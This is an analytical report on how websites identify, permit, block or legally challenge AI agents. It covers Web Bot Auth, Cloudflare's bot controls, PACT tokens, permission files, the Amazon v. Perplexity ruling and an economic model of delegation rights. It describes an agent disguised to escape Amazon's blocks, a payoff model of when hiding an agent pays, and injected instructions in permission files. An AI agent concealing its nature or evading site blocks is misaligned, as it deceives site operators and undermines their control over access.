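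The signature may also cover only the airline's host. In that case it is valid for any page or action there until it expires, so someone who copied the request could reuse the signature with different contents. The agent can prevent this by also signing the page address and a digest of the contents, but the draft doesn't require it. The provider also can't revoke a stolen key immediately. It can delete the key from the key file, but sites will go on accepting it until their saved copies of the file expire, which takes a day in the draft's example.

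The method also can't stop a blocked provider from starting again under a new domain. Meunier and Major designed it for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. They warn that a missing signature is no evidence of anything, because most requests, including those from people, don't have one.

Signing suits a remote browser best, because the provider controls the computer that holds the private key. Signing is harder for an agent in the traveller's own browser. A key copied to millions of laptops would not stay secret, and a separate key for each user would let sites track individual users, which Meunier and Major advise against. The provider could sign each request on its own servers, but that would add a step.

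Srinivasan reports that OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard had implemented signatures for agent traffic by January 2026, and warns that a cartel could form if only agents approved by a few identity providers could use the web. The danger comes from the lists of approved agents that sites and their network filters keep. Web Bot Auth itself doesn't require such approval, since anyone with a domain can publish a key.

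### The default settings of network filters

Many site owners leave part of the policy decision to Cloudflare. From July 2024, its customers could block all AI crawlers with one click (The Decoder, *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*). On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare replaced that option with separate controls for Search, Agent and Training bots, available to all customers, including non-paying ones (Cloudflare, *Your site, your rules*, 2026). Site owners can allow each category, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with advertisements.

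Cloudflare's Agent category includes both bots that fetch a page to answer a question in a chat and agents that operate a browser (Cloudflare, 2026). A restaurant that wants agents to book tables but doesn't want chatbots to summarise its menu can't separate the two with this setting alone.

For new domains that joined from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare by default blocks Agent and Training bots on pages with advertisements and allows Search bots everywhere. Owners can change these settings, but many small sites will probably keep them. ITdaily's *Cloudflare introduces new rules for managing AI bots* explains that Cloudflare treats an advertisement as a sign that a page depends on human attention. A marketplace that loses advertising income when agents do the shopping has the same reason to block them. Under Cloudflare's default, a new fare-comparison site funded by advertising would block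 the traveller's agent, while an airline's booking page without advertisements would admit it.

Cloudflare also now admits a verified bot only if the site allows its category, according to *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults*. The same post explained that Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot crawl for both search and training, so a site owner who blocked training would also have blocked Google's search crawler. On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced new controls and an "Accountable" designation, part of a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that sites could refuse training and remain in search results. A small agent provider probably has much less influence than those companies over how Cloudflare classifies its traffic.

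### Anonymous vouching

Web Bot Auth makes the provider's identity public, which would not suit a private person. Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) would let a visitor stay anonymous and still show that she is unlikely to be running thousands of bots. Cloudflare announced PACT on 22 June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify.

Mozilla observes that bots do harm mainly by sending many requests. If a site could limit each visitor's requests, it would not need to know who the visitor was. But the limit is useless if visitors can take on a new identity whenever they reach it, so it has to be tied to something scarce, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an account in good standing.

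Suppose the traveller pays for a VPN. The VPN company acts as what Mozilla calls an Anchor and gives her browser a few single-use tokens called Endorsements. When she visits the airline's site, her browser exchanges one for a Credential from the Moderator, the party that sets the site's limits. The Moderator is usually the site itself, though several sites can share one. The Credential contains a hidden counter. On each visit the Moderator learns only whether the counter is above a threshold, and it can raise the counter if she behaves well or lower it if she doesn't. The tokens don't reveal who she is, which Anchor vouched for her, or whether two visits came from the same browser.

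An agent can use its user's Credential, but the user loses access if the agent misbehaves. The site can't tell from the Credential alone whether the user or the agent is visiting, according to *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), a July draft of the underlying design. An agent provider can also become an Anchor and vouch for its own agents, and each site can decide whether to accept that provider's endorsements. A site can still refuse a visitor who presents a Credential.

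In Mozilla's design, the tokens prove only that an accepted Anchor vouched for the visitor and that she hasn't used up her allowance. They don't prove that "a human is in the loop", as Cloudflare's announcement said they would, because the traveller may have started the agent hours ago and gone to bed.

Because the Anchor is secret, the site has to give every newcomer the same allowance, in practice the one it would give customers of its least reliable Anchor. It also can't easily see which Anchor is vouching for abusers. Mozilla proposes to combine encrypted reports into a score for each Anchor, but that section of the July draft was still a placeholder. Mozilla expects that without such scores, sites would trust only a few well-known Anchors, which would then become gatekeepers themselves.

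Mozilla prefers this risk to the main alternative, in which the maker of a device vouches for the software on it. Apple has used such a system since 2022, and Google abandoned a similar proposal in 2023. If sites required this, people would need approved hardware to use the web, and a new browser or agent would need a large company's approval.

PACT was not yet in use on 31 July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026). The IETF has opened a mailing list to discuss the design but has not formed a working group for it.

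### Permission files

A site that has recognised an honest agent still needs a way to tell it the rules. Marro and colleagues propose a file called agent-permissions.json, which would set rules for clicking and filling in forms, much as robots.txt does for fetching pages. The site would publish the file at a fixed address and could link a different version from any page that needs its own rules.

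The file contains two kinds of rules. A resource rule allows or forbids an action, such as clicking or submitting a form, on a specified part of the page, and can set a condition. In the paper's examples, an agent may click "Post" at most ten times an hour, must ask a person before following a link, and may never click anything the site has marked as off limits. An action guideline is an ordinary sentence about behaviour that can't be tied to a single button, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users other than the site's administrators. The file can also point to an API or MCP connector, which Marro and colleagues want agents to prefer over the page.

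The agent's own browser-control software checks each click against the resource rules and cancels any forbidden click before it reaches the page. Action guidelines go into the model's prompt, and the model may misread them or fail to follow them. A malicious site could also use the guidelines to insert instructions meant to take control of the agent, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted text.

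Marro and colleagues built two prototypes. One is a Python library that lets an agent read and apply the file, and the other is a tool that crawls a site and turns its owner's plain-language rules into such a file. The prototypes show that developers could add the file to existing software with little work. Marro and colleagues report no trial that measured whether agents obeyed the rules or whether sites blocked fewer agents as a result.

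A dishonest agent can ignore the file. Its main benefit would be to let sites focus their blocking on agents that break published rules. Marro and colleagues expect it to appeal to shops, booking services and research archives, and much less to sites that depend on advertising.

### Permissions issued at login

The service enforces a scoped permission on its own servers, so the permission doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The airline usually issues the agent's token through a framework called OAuth, and the agent attaches it to each request. The airline checks that the token is genuine, still valid and covers the requested action. Under the traveller's $150 limit, the airline rejects a change that costs $180, whatever the agent has been told or tricked into doing.

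Unlike a Web Bot Auth signature, the token is evidence of the traveller's consent. But she has consented to a range of actions, not to each one, so an agent can still move her to the wrong day for $90. A token can also be stolen, and an ordinary one works for whoever holds it. A July 2026 draft at the IETF (2026) would use the same signature method as Web Bot Auth to tie each token to a private key held by the program that received it, so a thief would need that key as well.

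The main obstacle is that the service has to run a server that issues tokens, register the programs that may ask for them and handle expiry. Marro and colleagues consider this too much work for most small sites. Large services already do it. If a service issues no such tokens, an agent that signs in through the website can usually do everything the user can do there.

### When hiding pays

Most of these tools work better if agents identify themselves, but doing so also makes agents easier to block. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider gains $10 from each task its agent completes. Sites block declared agents 60% of the time, so declaring earns the provider 0.4 × $10 = $4 per attempt on average. Sites catch undeclared agents 20% of the time, and being caught costs the provider $20, for example through closed accounts or lost business, so hiding also earns 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $20 =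 $4. If sites blocked declared agents more than 60% of the time, the provider would earn more by hiding.

| | Declared agents blocked | Undeclared agents caught | Value of declaring | Value of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 20% | $4 | $4 |
| More blocking of declared agents | 70% | 20% | $3 | $4 |
| Less blocking of declared agents | 30% | 20% | $7 | $4 |
| Better detection | 60% | 30% | $4 | $1 |

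In general, if b is the share of declared attempts that sites block, d the share of undeclared attempts that they catch, G the gain from a task and C the cost of being caught, declaring pays when

b < d(1 + C/G)

Suppose an agent gains $10 from getting access to a site and loses $20 if it is caught hiding that it is an agent. Sites can then block declared agents up to three times as often as they catch undeclared ones before hiding becomes more profitable than declaring. Once sites catch a third of undeclared agents, hiding earns nothing on average, so declaring is more profitable as long as some sites admit declared agents.

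Providers differ greatly in how much they lose if they are caught hiding an agent. Meta or OpenAI could lose access for millions of users and might face a lawsuit. An unknown provider can change its name and start again. If it loses only the failed task when caught, hiding is worth $8, and it will declare its agent only if sites block declared agents less than 20% of the time. A policy strict enough to keep out small, disreputable providers may therefore mostly keep out well-known ones, because they identify themselves.

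Each site also has a reason to block more agents than is good for sites as a group. A site that turns away declared agents protects its advertising income or needs fewer fraud checks, and its decision alone has little effect on what providers do elsewhere. But if thousands of sites do the same, perhaps because a network filter blocks declared agents by default, more providers will disguise their agents and every site will have to spend more on detection. A site can avoid some of this by giving declared agents limited access. For example, an airline could let them search fares and hold a seat but ask the traveller to confirm the payment, so that an honest provider has access it could lose by disguising its agents.

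## Whether a platform can lawfully shut out an agent its customer has chosen

As of December 2026, a shop in the United States may program its site to block AI agents and forbid them in its terms of service. It has a much weaker case for accusing an agent's provider of hacking, at least when the agent works in the customer's own browser. That limit comes from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the first in which a federal appeals court applied the main US hacking law to an AI agent.

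### From the first warning to the appeal

Perplexity, an AI startup, released its Comet browser in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not admit Perplexity's AI products, according to Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

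According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon's complaint traces the dispute to November 2024, when a Perplexity tool called Buy with Pro ordered goods through Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed. In August 2025, Amazon first detected the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser operating in its shop. Amazon initially blocked the agent, but alleges that Perplexity then released new versions of the browser to escape detection. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly disguised the agent.

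On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba accused Perplexity of covertly entering Amazon's sites and told it to stop (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued a few days later. Its complaint described a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threat bullying by a large corporation that wanted to block innovation.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court for Northern California, said the case was close but sided with Amazon. On 9 March she issued a preliminary injunction, which bars a defendant from doing something while the lawsuit continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's, which she considered necessary. She delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, which it did the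 next day. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, then suspended the injunction until it could rule.

Three judges heard the appeal in June. According to a Reuters report that Stockopedia carried, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Tung added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. On 4 August the judges cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to Chesney's court.

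### What the court meant by "access"

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress first passed in 1984. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law against hacking, but it also lets victims sue. Under the provision that Amazon used, it had to show that Perplexity

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. did so without authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had,
3. obtained information by doing so,
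4. obtained it from a "protected computer", a term that covers any computer used in interstate commerce, and
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Chesney had concentrated on authorisation, but the appeals court decided the case on access alone. It therefore didn't rule on whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, or whether the hours Amazon's staff spent building tools to block Comet counted as a loss.

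The court found no access by Perplexity because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Suppose a customer asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon. Comet, the browser on her laptop, requests the page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to click on a particular kettle. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which then sends the next request to Amazon. Smith found the clearest account of this arrangement in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined.

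The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. Smith read that word as covering people and companies but not software, so the Assistant could only be a tool, and the court had to decide who had used it to access Amazon's computers. Following the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, Smith took "access" to mean entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder or database. The customer's browser entered Amazon's system. Perplexity received screenshots from the browser and sent instructions back, which Smith held did not by themselves amount to entry. So the customer had accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

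Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applies to the CFAA even in a civil suit, because the same words also define the crime. If Perplexity were hacking Amazon, a customer who told the Assistant to buy a kettle might be guilty of helping it do so, and Smith doubted that Congress had intended that.

The test can't depend only on which computer sends the request, though. A criminal who secretly uses thousands of strangers' laptops to break into a bank never connects to the bank directly either, but is plainly the one breaking in. Comet's users, by contrast, install the software and ask it to shop. The ruling makes most sense if it rests on both the customer's computer making the connection and the customer having asked for it.

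The opinion is less convincing on California's computer crime law, under which Amazon also sued. That law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer's functions, and Perplexity's instructions arguably cause such input. Smith replied that the question under this law is still which person caused the access, and gave the same answer as before.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. One example in the complaint, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, was that Comet did not offer customers the option of adding a product to a delivery already on its way. Smith considered this kind of harm too abstract. Amazon also cited researchers who had found security risks in Comet, but according to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert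 could not fully reproduce them. Only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. However, Amazon had asked for the injunction on the day it sued and may produce better evidence before a trial.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (FindLaw, 2026). In its petition, Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

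### Whose permission counts

Ten years earlier, the same court had ruled for the platform in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a site that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it rewarded users for inviting friends and, with their consent, sent invitations through Facebook's messaging system. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop, but Power Ventures carried on. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held it liable under the CFAA for what it did after receiving the letter.

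The judges in that case compared Facebook to a bank. If a woman lends a friend the key to her safe-deposit box and he turns up at the bank with a shotgun, the bank can throw him out even though he has her permission to open the box, because he needs the bank's permission too. Tung's question about the key draws on this analogy, which suits Amazon well because Amazon had repeatedly warned Perplexity.

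Smith distinguished the earlier case because the court in 2016 had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers and had discussed only whether it had authorisation. Perplexity won because the court found no access, so its win did not depend on whether a customer's permission is enough. *Power Ventures* therefore remains the law in the western states. If an agent provider accesses a shop's computers after the shop has told it to stop, the customer's consent probably won't protect it.

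MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban* reports Perplexity's fallback argument that, even if its agent had accessed Amazon, account holders had authorised the agent to see their own private information. This argument is stronger for the information than for the servers, which Amazon owns and has to keep running for everyone else. A customer may read her order history aloud to anyone she likes, so it seems odd that it would be an offence for software to read the same page for her.

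On the question of who was acting, Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at Amazon's checkout without Apple entering Amazon's computers. Amazon answered that Safari displays pages, while the Assistant navigates them on instructions from Perplexity's servers. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reported that Amazon described the customers as intermediaries between Perplexity and Amazon.com. Each side is partly right, because the customer decides that she wants a kettle and Perplexity's servers determine what to click.

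Amazon's other complaint was that the Assistant did not identify itself in its user agent string. Amazon can reasonably say that it needs to know when software is operating an account that holds addresses and payment details, especially since screenshots of the account go to another company. But Smith noted that identification would also have let Amazon block the Assistant, and Amazon had already said that it would not allow Perplexity's products. Perplexity could not have identified its agent without losing access to the shop, so the dispute over disclosure was largely about permission.

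The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, supported Perplexity out of concern for journalism and research. They pointed out that journalists and researchers study platforms with scrapers and with browser extensions that volunteers allow into their accounts. For example, a researcher might ask volunteers to install an extension that records which political advertisements they see. If the platform's refusal overrode the volunteers' consent, the platform could use the CFAA, a criminal law, to stop an investigation of itself. This is a good argument against reading the CFAA broadly, but it doesn't show that a shop should have no remedy, since a court can enforce a contract without treating a breach as a crime.

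### Agents that work differently from Comet

Smith limited the ruling to the Assistant as the parties had described it, and expressly left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would be accessing Amazon's servers. Law firms have therefore advised caution. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) tells agent providers not to connect their own computers directly to the sites their agents use. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns them not to treat the decision as blanket permission to get around a site's restrictions.

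Remote browsers like those Muse and ChatGPT use make the kind of connection that Wilson Sonsini advises against, because the provider's computer requests every page from the shop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* concludes that agents carry more risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay.

The provider could still argue that the customer signs in and sets the task, and that a rented computer can be her tool just as much as a browser on her laptop. An old copyright case, *Cablevision*, offers some support. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls it in a comment on the lawyer Kieran McCarthy's analysis, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Cablevision recorded television programmes for its customers on its own equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies, because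 they pressed the button. By the same reasoning, perhaps a customer who uses an agent on Meta's computer is the one entering the shop.

Goldman also cites a case that points the other way, Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, a company whose software bought scarce concert tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, ticket brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG kept helping them, for instance by routing their requests through many network addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what each provider does for its users, with inconsistent results and high legal costs.

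An agent that runs for days raises a different problem. Suppose the customer tells it once to keep the house supplied with coffee, and it visits the shop on the sixth day while she is asleep. If it runs on her computer, the provider's servers still don't contact the shop. But the provider's model decides when to visit and what to buy, whereas the Assistant in Amazon's case depended on the user's direction. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) predicts that an agent's autonomy and the developer's control over it will become central to such cases.

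Hinderaker's question about intent is also harder to answer for this agent. The customer presumably intends any visit that her standing order requires. If the agent opens a part of the site unrelated to coffee, she didn't intend that, and the provider may not know about it. Since the CFAA covers only intentional access, it's possible that nobody has violated it.

The provider has the weakest defence if its servers sign in to the shop directly, with no browser in between. This design is the closest to *Power Ventures*, and it may also matter in Amazon's own case. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse and accuses Perplexity of misleading a court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If that statement is that the servers never contact Amazon's, and Amazon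 can prove it false, the August ruling would lose the fact it most depends on. There appears to have been no ruling on the amended complaint by early December 2026.

| Design | Computer that contacts the shop | CFAA claim against the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Comet's Assistant, as described to the court | Customer's | Unlikely to succeed |
| Agent running for days on the customer's computer | Customer's | Open; depends on how much the provider controls |
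| Remote browser | Provider's | Open; stronger for the shop than in Comet's case |
| Provider's servers sign in directly | Provider's | Open; closest to *Power Ventures* |

The ruling gives providers a reason to prefer agents that run on the customer's computer. Those agents could be harder to identify, because signed requests work best with remote browsers. If providers choose them, shops that want to know which visitors are agents may be worse off.

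### Contracts and torts

The appeals court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. According to Constantin, the amended complaint also relies on contract law. An earlier case shows why a contract claim might succeed. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the CFAA, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. Ropes & Gray report that the case ended in 2022 with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on hiQ.

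A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon's customers accepted its Conditions of Use when they opened their accounts, but an agent provider may never have accepted them. Buy with Pro could help Amazon, because a company that manages its own Amazon accounts has presumably accepted Amazon's terms for them. A shop would probably have to rely on tortious interference against a provider with no account. It would have to prove that the provider knew about the customers' contracts and deliberately caused customers to break them. A letter telling the provider to stop would help prove that it knew.

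Another possible claim is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with somebody's movable property, in this case a server. California's courts require evidence of harm. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the state's supreme court held that a former employee's unwanted emails were not a trespass because they neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. A single purchase by an agent does no such harm, so a shop would have to show that agents together were slowing its site or taking up significant capacity. Wilson Sonsini also mention the federal ban on circumventing technical protections for copyrighted works, which applies more naturally to a publisher's articles than to a customer's purchases.

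European law gave more weight to contract in at least one comparable dispute. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Ryanair v PR Aviation*, about a price-comparison site that collected fares automatically from Ryanair's website. Visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that prohibited automated collection. The court held that if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protected the flight data, EU database law left Ryanair free to restrict use of the data by contract, subject to national law. The comparison site was collecting fares for its own business, so the decision doesn't settle what happens when an agent acts inside a customer's account.

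If the customer is the one accessing the shop, the shop may be able to sue her. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring hacking or other claims against Perplexity's users. A hacking claim looks unlikely to succeed, because a customer is entitled to enter her own account and courts have become reluctant to treat a breach of a website's terms as a crime. A contract claim is more plausible. Goldman worries that sites will respond to the ruling by adding contractual barriers, and that people could then face legal trouble for ordinary browsing unless they checked every site's terms. But Goldman also sees reason to give legal force to an explicit refusal like Amazon's, since server operators need some way to keep hostile visitors out.

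### How Amazon shut out Muse

Amazon was able to block Meta's agent, Muse, without going to court. Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of Sunday 20 September. Constantin reported that customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

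Amazon relied on a rule in its Conditions of Use and enforced it with a technical block on its own servers. The August decision did not prevent this, because the appeals court only lifted a ban on Perplexity and did not order Amazon to let any agent in. Whether some other law should require platforms to admit agents is a separate question.

Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta says the agent never sees them. Both can be true, because Meta's systems can store a password without showing it to the AI model. If Meta does store passwords, the risk to a shop depends on how well Meta protects them, which the shop can't check for itself.

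Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared Meta's agent, Muse, to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison suits a business that lists restaurants and takes orders for them. It suits Muse less well if one thinks of the agent as the customer's assistant, because a restaurant doesn't usually ask who is phoning on a diner's behalf. But Muse works for millions of people, unlike an assistant employed by one diner.

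Manic describes the hacking statute, the CFAA, as "gone" by the time Amazon blocked Muse. That is nearly right for Comet but overstated for Muse. Muse can use a remote browser, so Meta may contact Amazon directly, which is one of the situations the Ninth Circuit left open. Amazon has also told Meta plainly that it refuses the agent, as Facebook told Power Ventures. If Meta found a way around the block, Amazon could bring another CFAA claim with better facts than it had against Perplexity.

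A remote browser is also easier to block than Comet, because Comet's requests look like the customer's ordinary browsing. Agents like Comet are therefore the hardest to detect as well as the hardest to challenge under the CFAA. To keep them out, Amazon may have to enforce its terms against the customers who use them, for example by suspending their accounts, and lose their orders.

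## Who should decide whether a user may delegate to an agent

Amazon could shut out Muse because American law mostly lets the service decide whether a user may delegate to an agent. Zhang and Xu ask whether the user should decide instead, either in every case or only when her agent has passed a safety test. They favour requiring the test, and use an economic model to work out how each rule would affect investment and safety.

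### What the right would cover

Zhang and Xu define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have a software agent do things in her account that she may already do by hand. She remains the customer, the agent only represents her, and she can withdraw its authority at any time. The right covers only her use of the account, so it gives her no claim to the platform's code, servers or data.

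A delegation right differs from account transfer, data portability and API access. In the flight example, the traveller remains the airline's customer when an agent acts for her, whereas transferring her account to a friend would make the friend the customer. Data portability would let her take her past bookings to another company, but an airline could allow that and still ban agents. With an API, the airline chooses which functions to offer. A delegation right starts from what she can already do on the airline's website, although the airline could use an API to provide it.

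### Three rules in an invented example

Suppose a user and an agent provider have to invest 60 to make an agent work well on one marketplace, and the finished agent is worth 100 to them. All the figures are invented.

Under platform control, the marketplace can wait until they have spent the 60 and then threaten to block the agent unless they hand over half of the 100. They would accept, because 50 is better than nothing, but they would lose 10 overall. If they see this coming, they won't invest. Economists call it hold-up when one party extracts better terms because its partner has already made an investment that is worth little elsewhere.

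Under user control, the marketplace can't block the agent. The user and the provider keep the whole 100, so they invest and gain 40. But the agent also overloads servers, triggers false fraud alarms and exposes other people's data. The marketplace and those people lose 50 as a result, and the user and the provider ignore that loss because it doesn't fall on them.

Certified delegation protects only agents that pass a safety test. Suppose passing costs 10 and cuts the harm to 5. The user and the provider still gain 30, so they invest and certify the agent. If they skipped the test, the marketplace could again demand half.

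| Rule | Value created | Investment | Certification | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User control | 100 | 60 | 0 | 50 | −10 |
| Certified delegation | 100 | 60 | 10 | 5 | 25 |

The ranking depends on how much harm an uncertified agent does. If the harm were below 15, user control would rank above certification, because the burden of the test would exceed the harm it prevented. If the harm were above 40, even platform control, under which nothing happens, would rank above user control.

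Hold-up also requires an investment that is worth little elsewhere. An article in Lawfare describes a possible example. Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, changed its terms to stop companies such as Glean, which makes an AI search tool, from using Slack data. Any investment Glean had made in searching Slack presumably lost much of its value. Muse and Dots are less exposed because they work on many sites, and Meta and OpenAI launched them without any protected right. Hold-up is a greater threat to a provider that builds for one platform, or to a user who has spent weeks setting up tasks there.

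### How the model divides the gains

The full model has a user, an agent provider and a platform. First, the law gives one of them control. Each party then makes an investment that it can't recover. They bargain over the gains, and finally the agent does its work and each party collects its share.

The user invests an amount u in setting up tasks and checking results. The provider invests a in making the agent reliable and safe on this platform, and the platform invests p in servers, sign-in and fraud prevention. With the baseline parameters that Zhang and Xu chose, the value created is

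V = 10 × u^0.2 × a^0.3 × p^0.25

and the expected harm to the platform and third parties is

K = 0.15 / (1 + 2a)

Each exponent measures how much an investment affects V. For example, raising a by 10% raises V by about 3%. The investments cost 0.5u², 0.6a² and 0.4p².

The parties divide the gains by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party its average contribution. Imagine the three joining in each of the six possible orders, record how much each adds when it joins, and take the average. Let G be V − K, the gain when all three cooperate. Let UA be what the user and the agent provider can achieve without the platform's cooperation, UP what the user and the platform can achieve without the agent, and AP what the provider and the platform can achieve without the user's investment. The shares are

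user = (2G + UA + UP − 2AP) / 6

provider = (2G + UA + AP − 2UP) / 6

platform = (2G + UP + AP − 2UA) / 6

The law changes only UA. If the platform can block the agent, UA is zero. If the user has a protected right to delegate, she and the provider can proceed through her browser, and UA is 2.5 × u^0.2 × a^0.3.

Suppose G is 100, UP is 40 and AP is 20 (also invented figures). When UA rises from 0 to 30, the user's share rises from 33.3 to 38.3 and the provider's from 23.3 to 28.3, while the platform's falls from 43.3 to 33.3. All three cooperate in both cases, but the right strengthens the user and the provider because they no longer need the platform's agreement.

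A protected right to delegate also gives agent providers more reason to invest. A provider pays the full cost of improving its agent but receives only part of the added value. With a protected right, it keeps an extra sixth of any increase in UA, which it would lose under platform control.

In the model, the provider spends too little on safety under user control. Harm reduces G, and the provider receives a third of G, so it gets only a third of the benefit of making its agent safer. The same is true under platform control, and harm is slightly lower under user control because the provider invests more. But the model assumes that the three parties always reach an agreement and the agent always runs, so it leaves out an important way a platform can prevent harm, by keeping a dangerous agent out altogether.

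Certification adds a maximum level of expected harm, S. If K is no higher than S, the user has a protected right, and otherwise the platform may refuse the agent. To pass, the provider must invest at least

a = (0.15/S − 1) / 2

The provider's reward for passing is UA/6, the increase in its share. If meeting the standard costs more than that, the provider stays uncertified and the platform keeps its veto. But certification does little to reduce harm if the standard is too lax. Because test results can be wrong, a certifier that wants to be nearly sure an agent is safe also has to require a margin, which makes the standard stricter in practice and excludes some safe agents.

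### What the simulations can't show

Zhang and Xu calculated the results for each rule and compared them with the best possible outcome, in which the total gain is 10.90.

| Rule | Provider's investment | Total gain | Shortfall from the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation, best standard | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

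User control barely raises the provider's investment, while certification nearly doubles it. The best certification standard was S = 0.0305, and any standard between 0.022 and 0.047 outperformed both other rules.

However, the parameters include no cost for certifying agents, so the figure of 9.86 holds only if certification is free. Certification's advantage over user control is 0.87, so a scheme that cost more than that to run would be worse than user control alone. The best standard also requires more investment than the provider would choose to make. Zhang and Xu suggest that the provider might need subsidies, lower access fees or reduced liability. Without these, it might not certify at all.

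The model also uses a single number, a, for both skill and safety, so a provider that invests enough to pass the safety test also gets better at its tasks. In reality, it could pass by keeping better logs without improving at those tasks. This matters because nearly all of the simulated benefit comes from investment. One scenario, loosely based on the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, represents online shopping with an assumed value of $50 billion a year. The provider's exponent is 0.32, the platform's is 0.25 and the baseline harm is 0.12. User control beats platform control by $0.52 billion a year, and certification adds another $2.80 billion. In the paper's breakdown of the benefit of certification, investment contributes $3.73 billion and lower harm $0.05 billion.

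A second scenario represents a messaging service, where an agent reads other people's messages and the platform matters more. Its assumed value is $30 billion, the provider's exponent is 0.18, the platform's is 0.42 and the baseline harm is 0.22. User control leads platform control by only $0.07 billion, and certification adds $1.05 billion.

Platform control reduced the provider's investment in all 14 variations on the baseline, and certification performed best in 13. But according to a note left in the paper, the list of variations may need correcting to match the code. Some printed results also don't fit the formulas. For example, the paper gives expected harm under the best standard as 0.020, although the standard is 0.0305 and the provider only just meets it.

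Zhang and Xu describe their simulations as illustrations. They chose the parameters instead of measuring them, so the results can show that the argument is internally consistent, but they can't show how much investment Amazon's refusals have prevented. Better evidence would come from tracking what providers spend on a platform before and after it opens or closes to agents.

### Who sets the standard, and who pays for the test

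A platform knows its own systems best, but it may use safety rules to keep out a rival or protect its advertising. A government agency has less reason to do that, but may update its rules too slowly. Where platforms compete with agent providers, Zhang and Xu therefore lean towards letting independent auditors decide, under public oversight.

In June 2026 the Office of Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which would put a similar scheme into US law. The Act would apply to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Agent providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and independent bodies could certify them. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, and it was then pending in a Senate committee.

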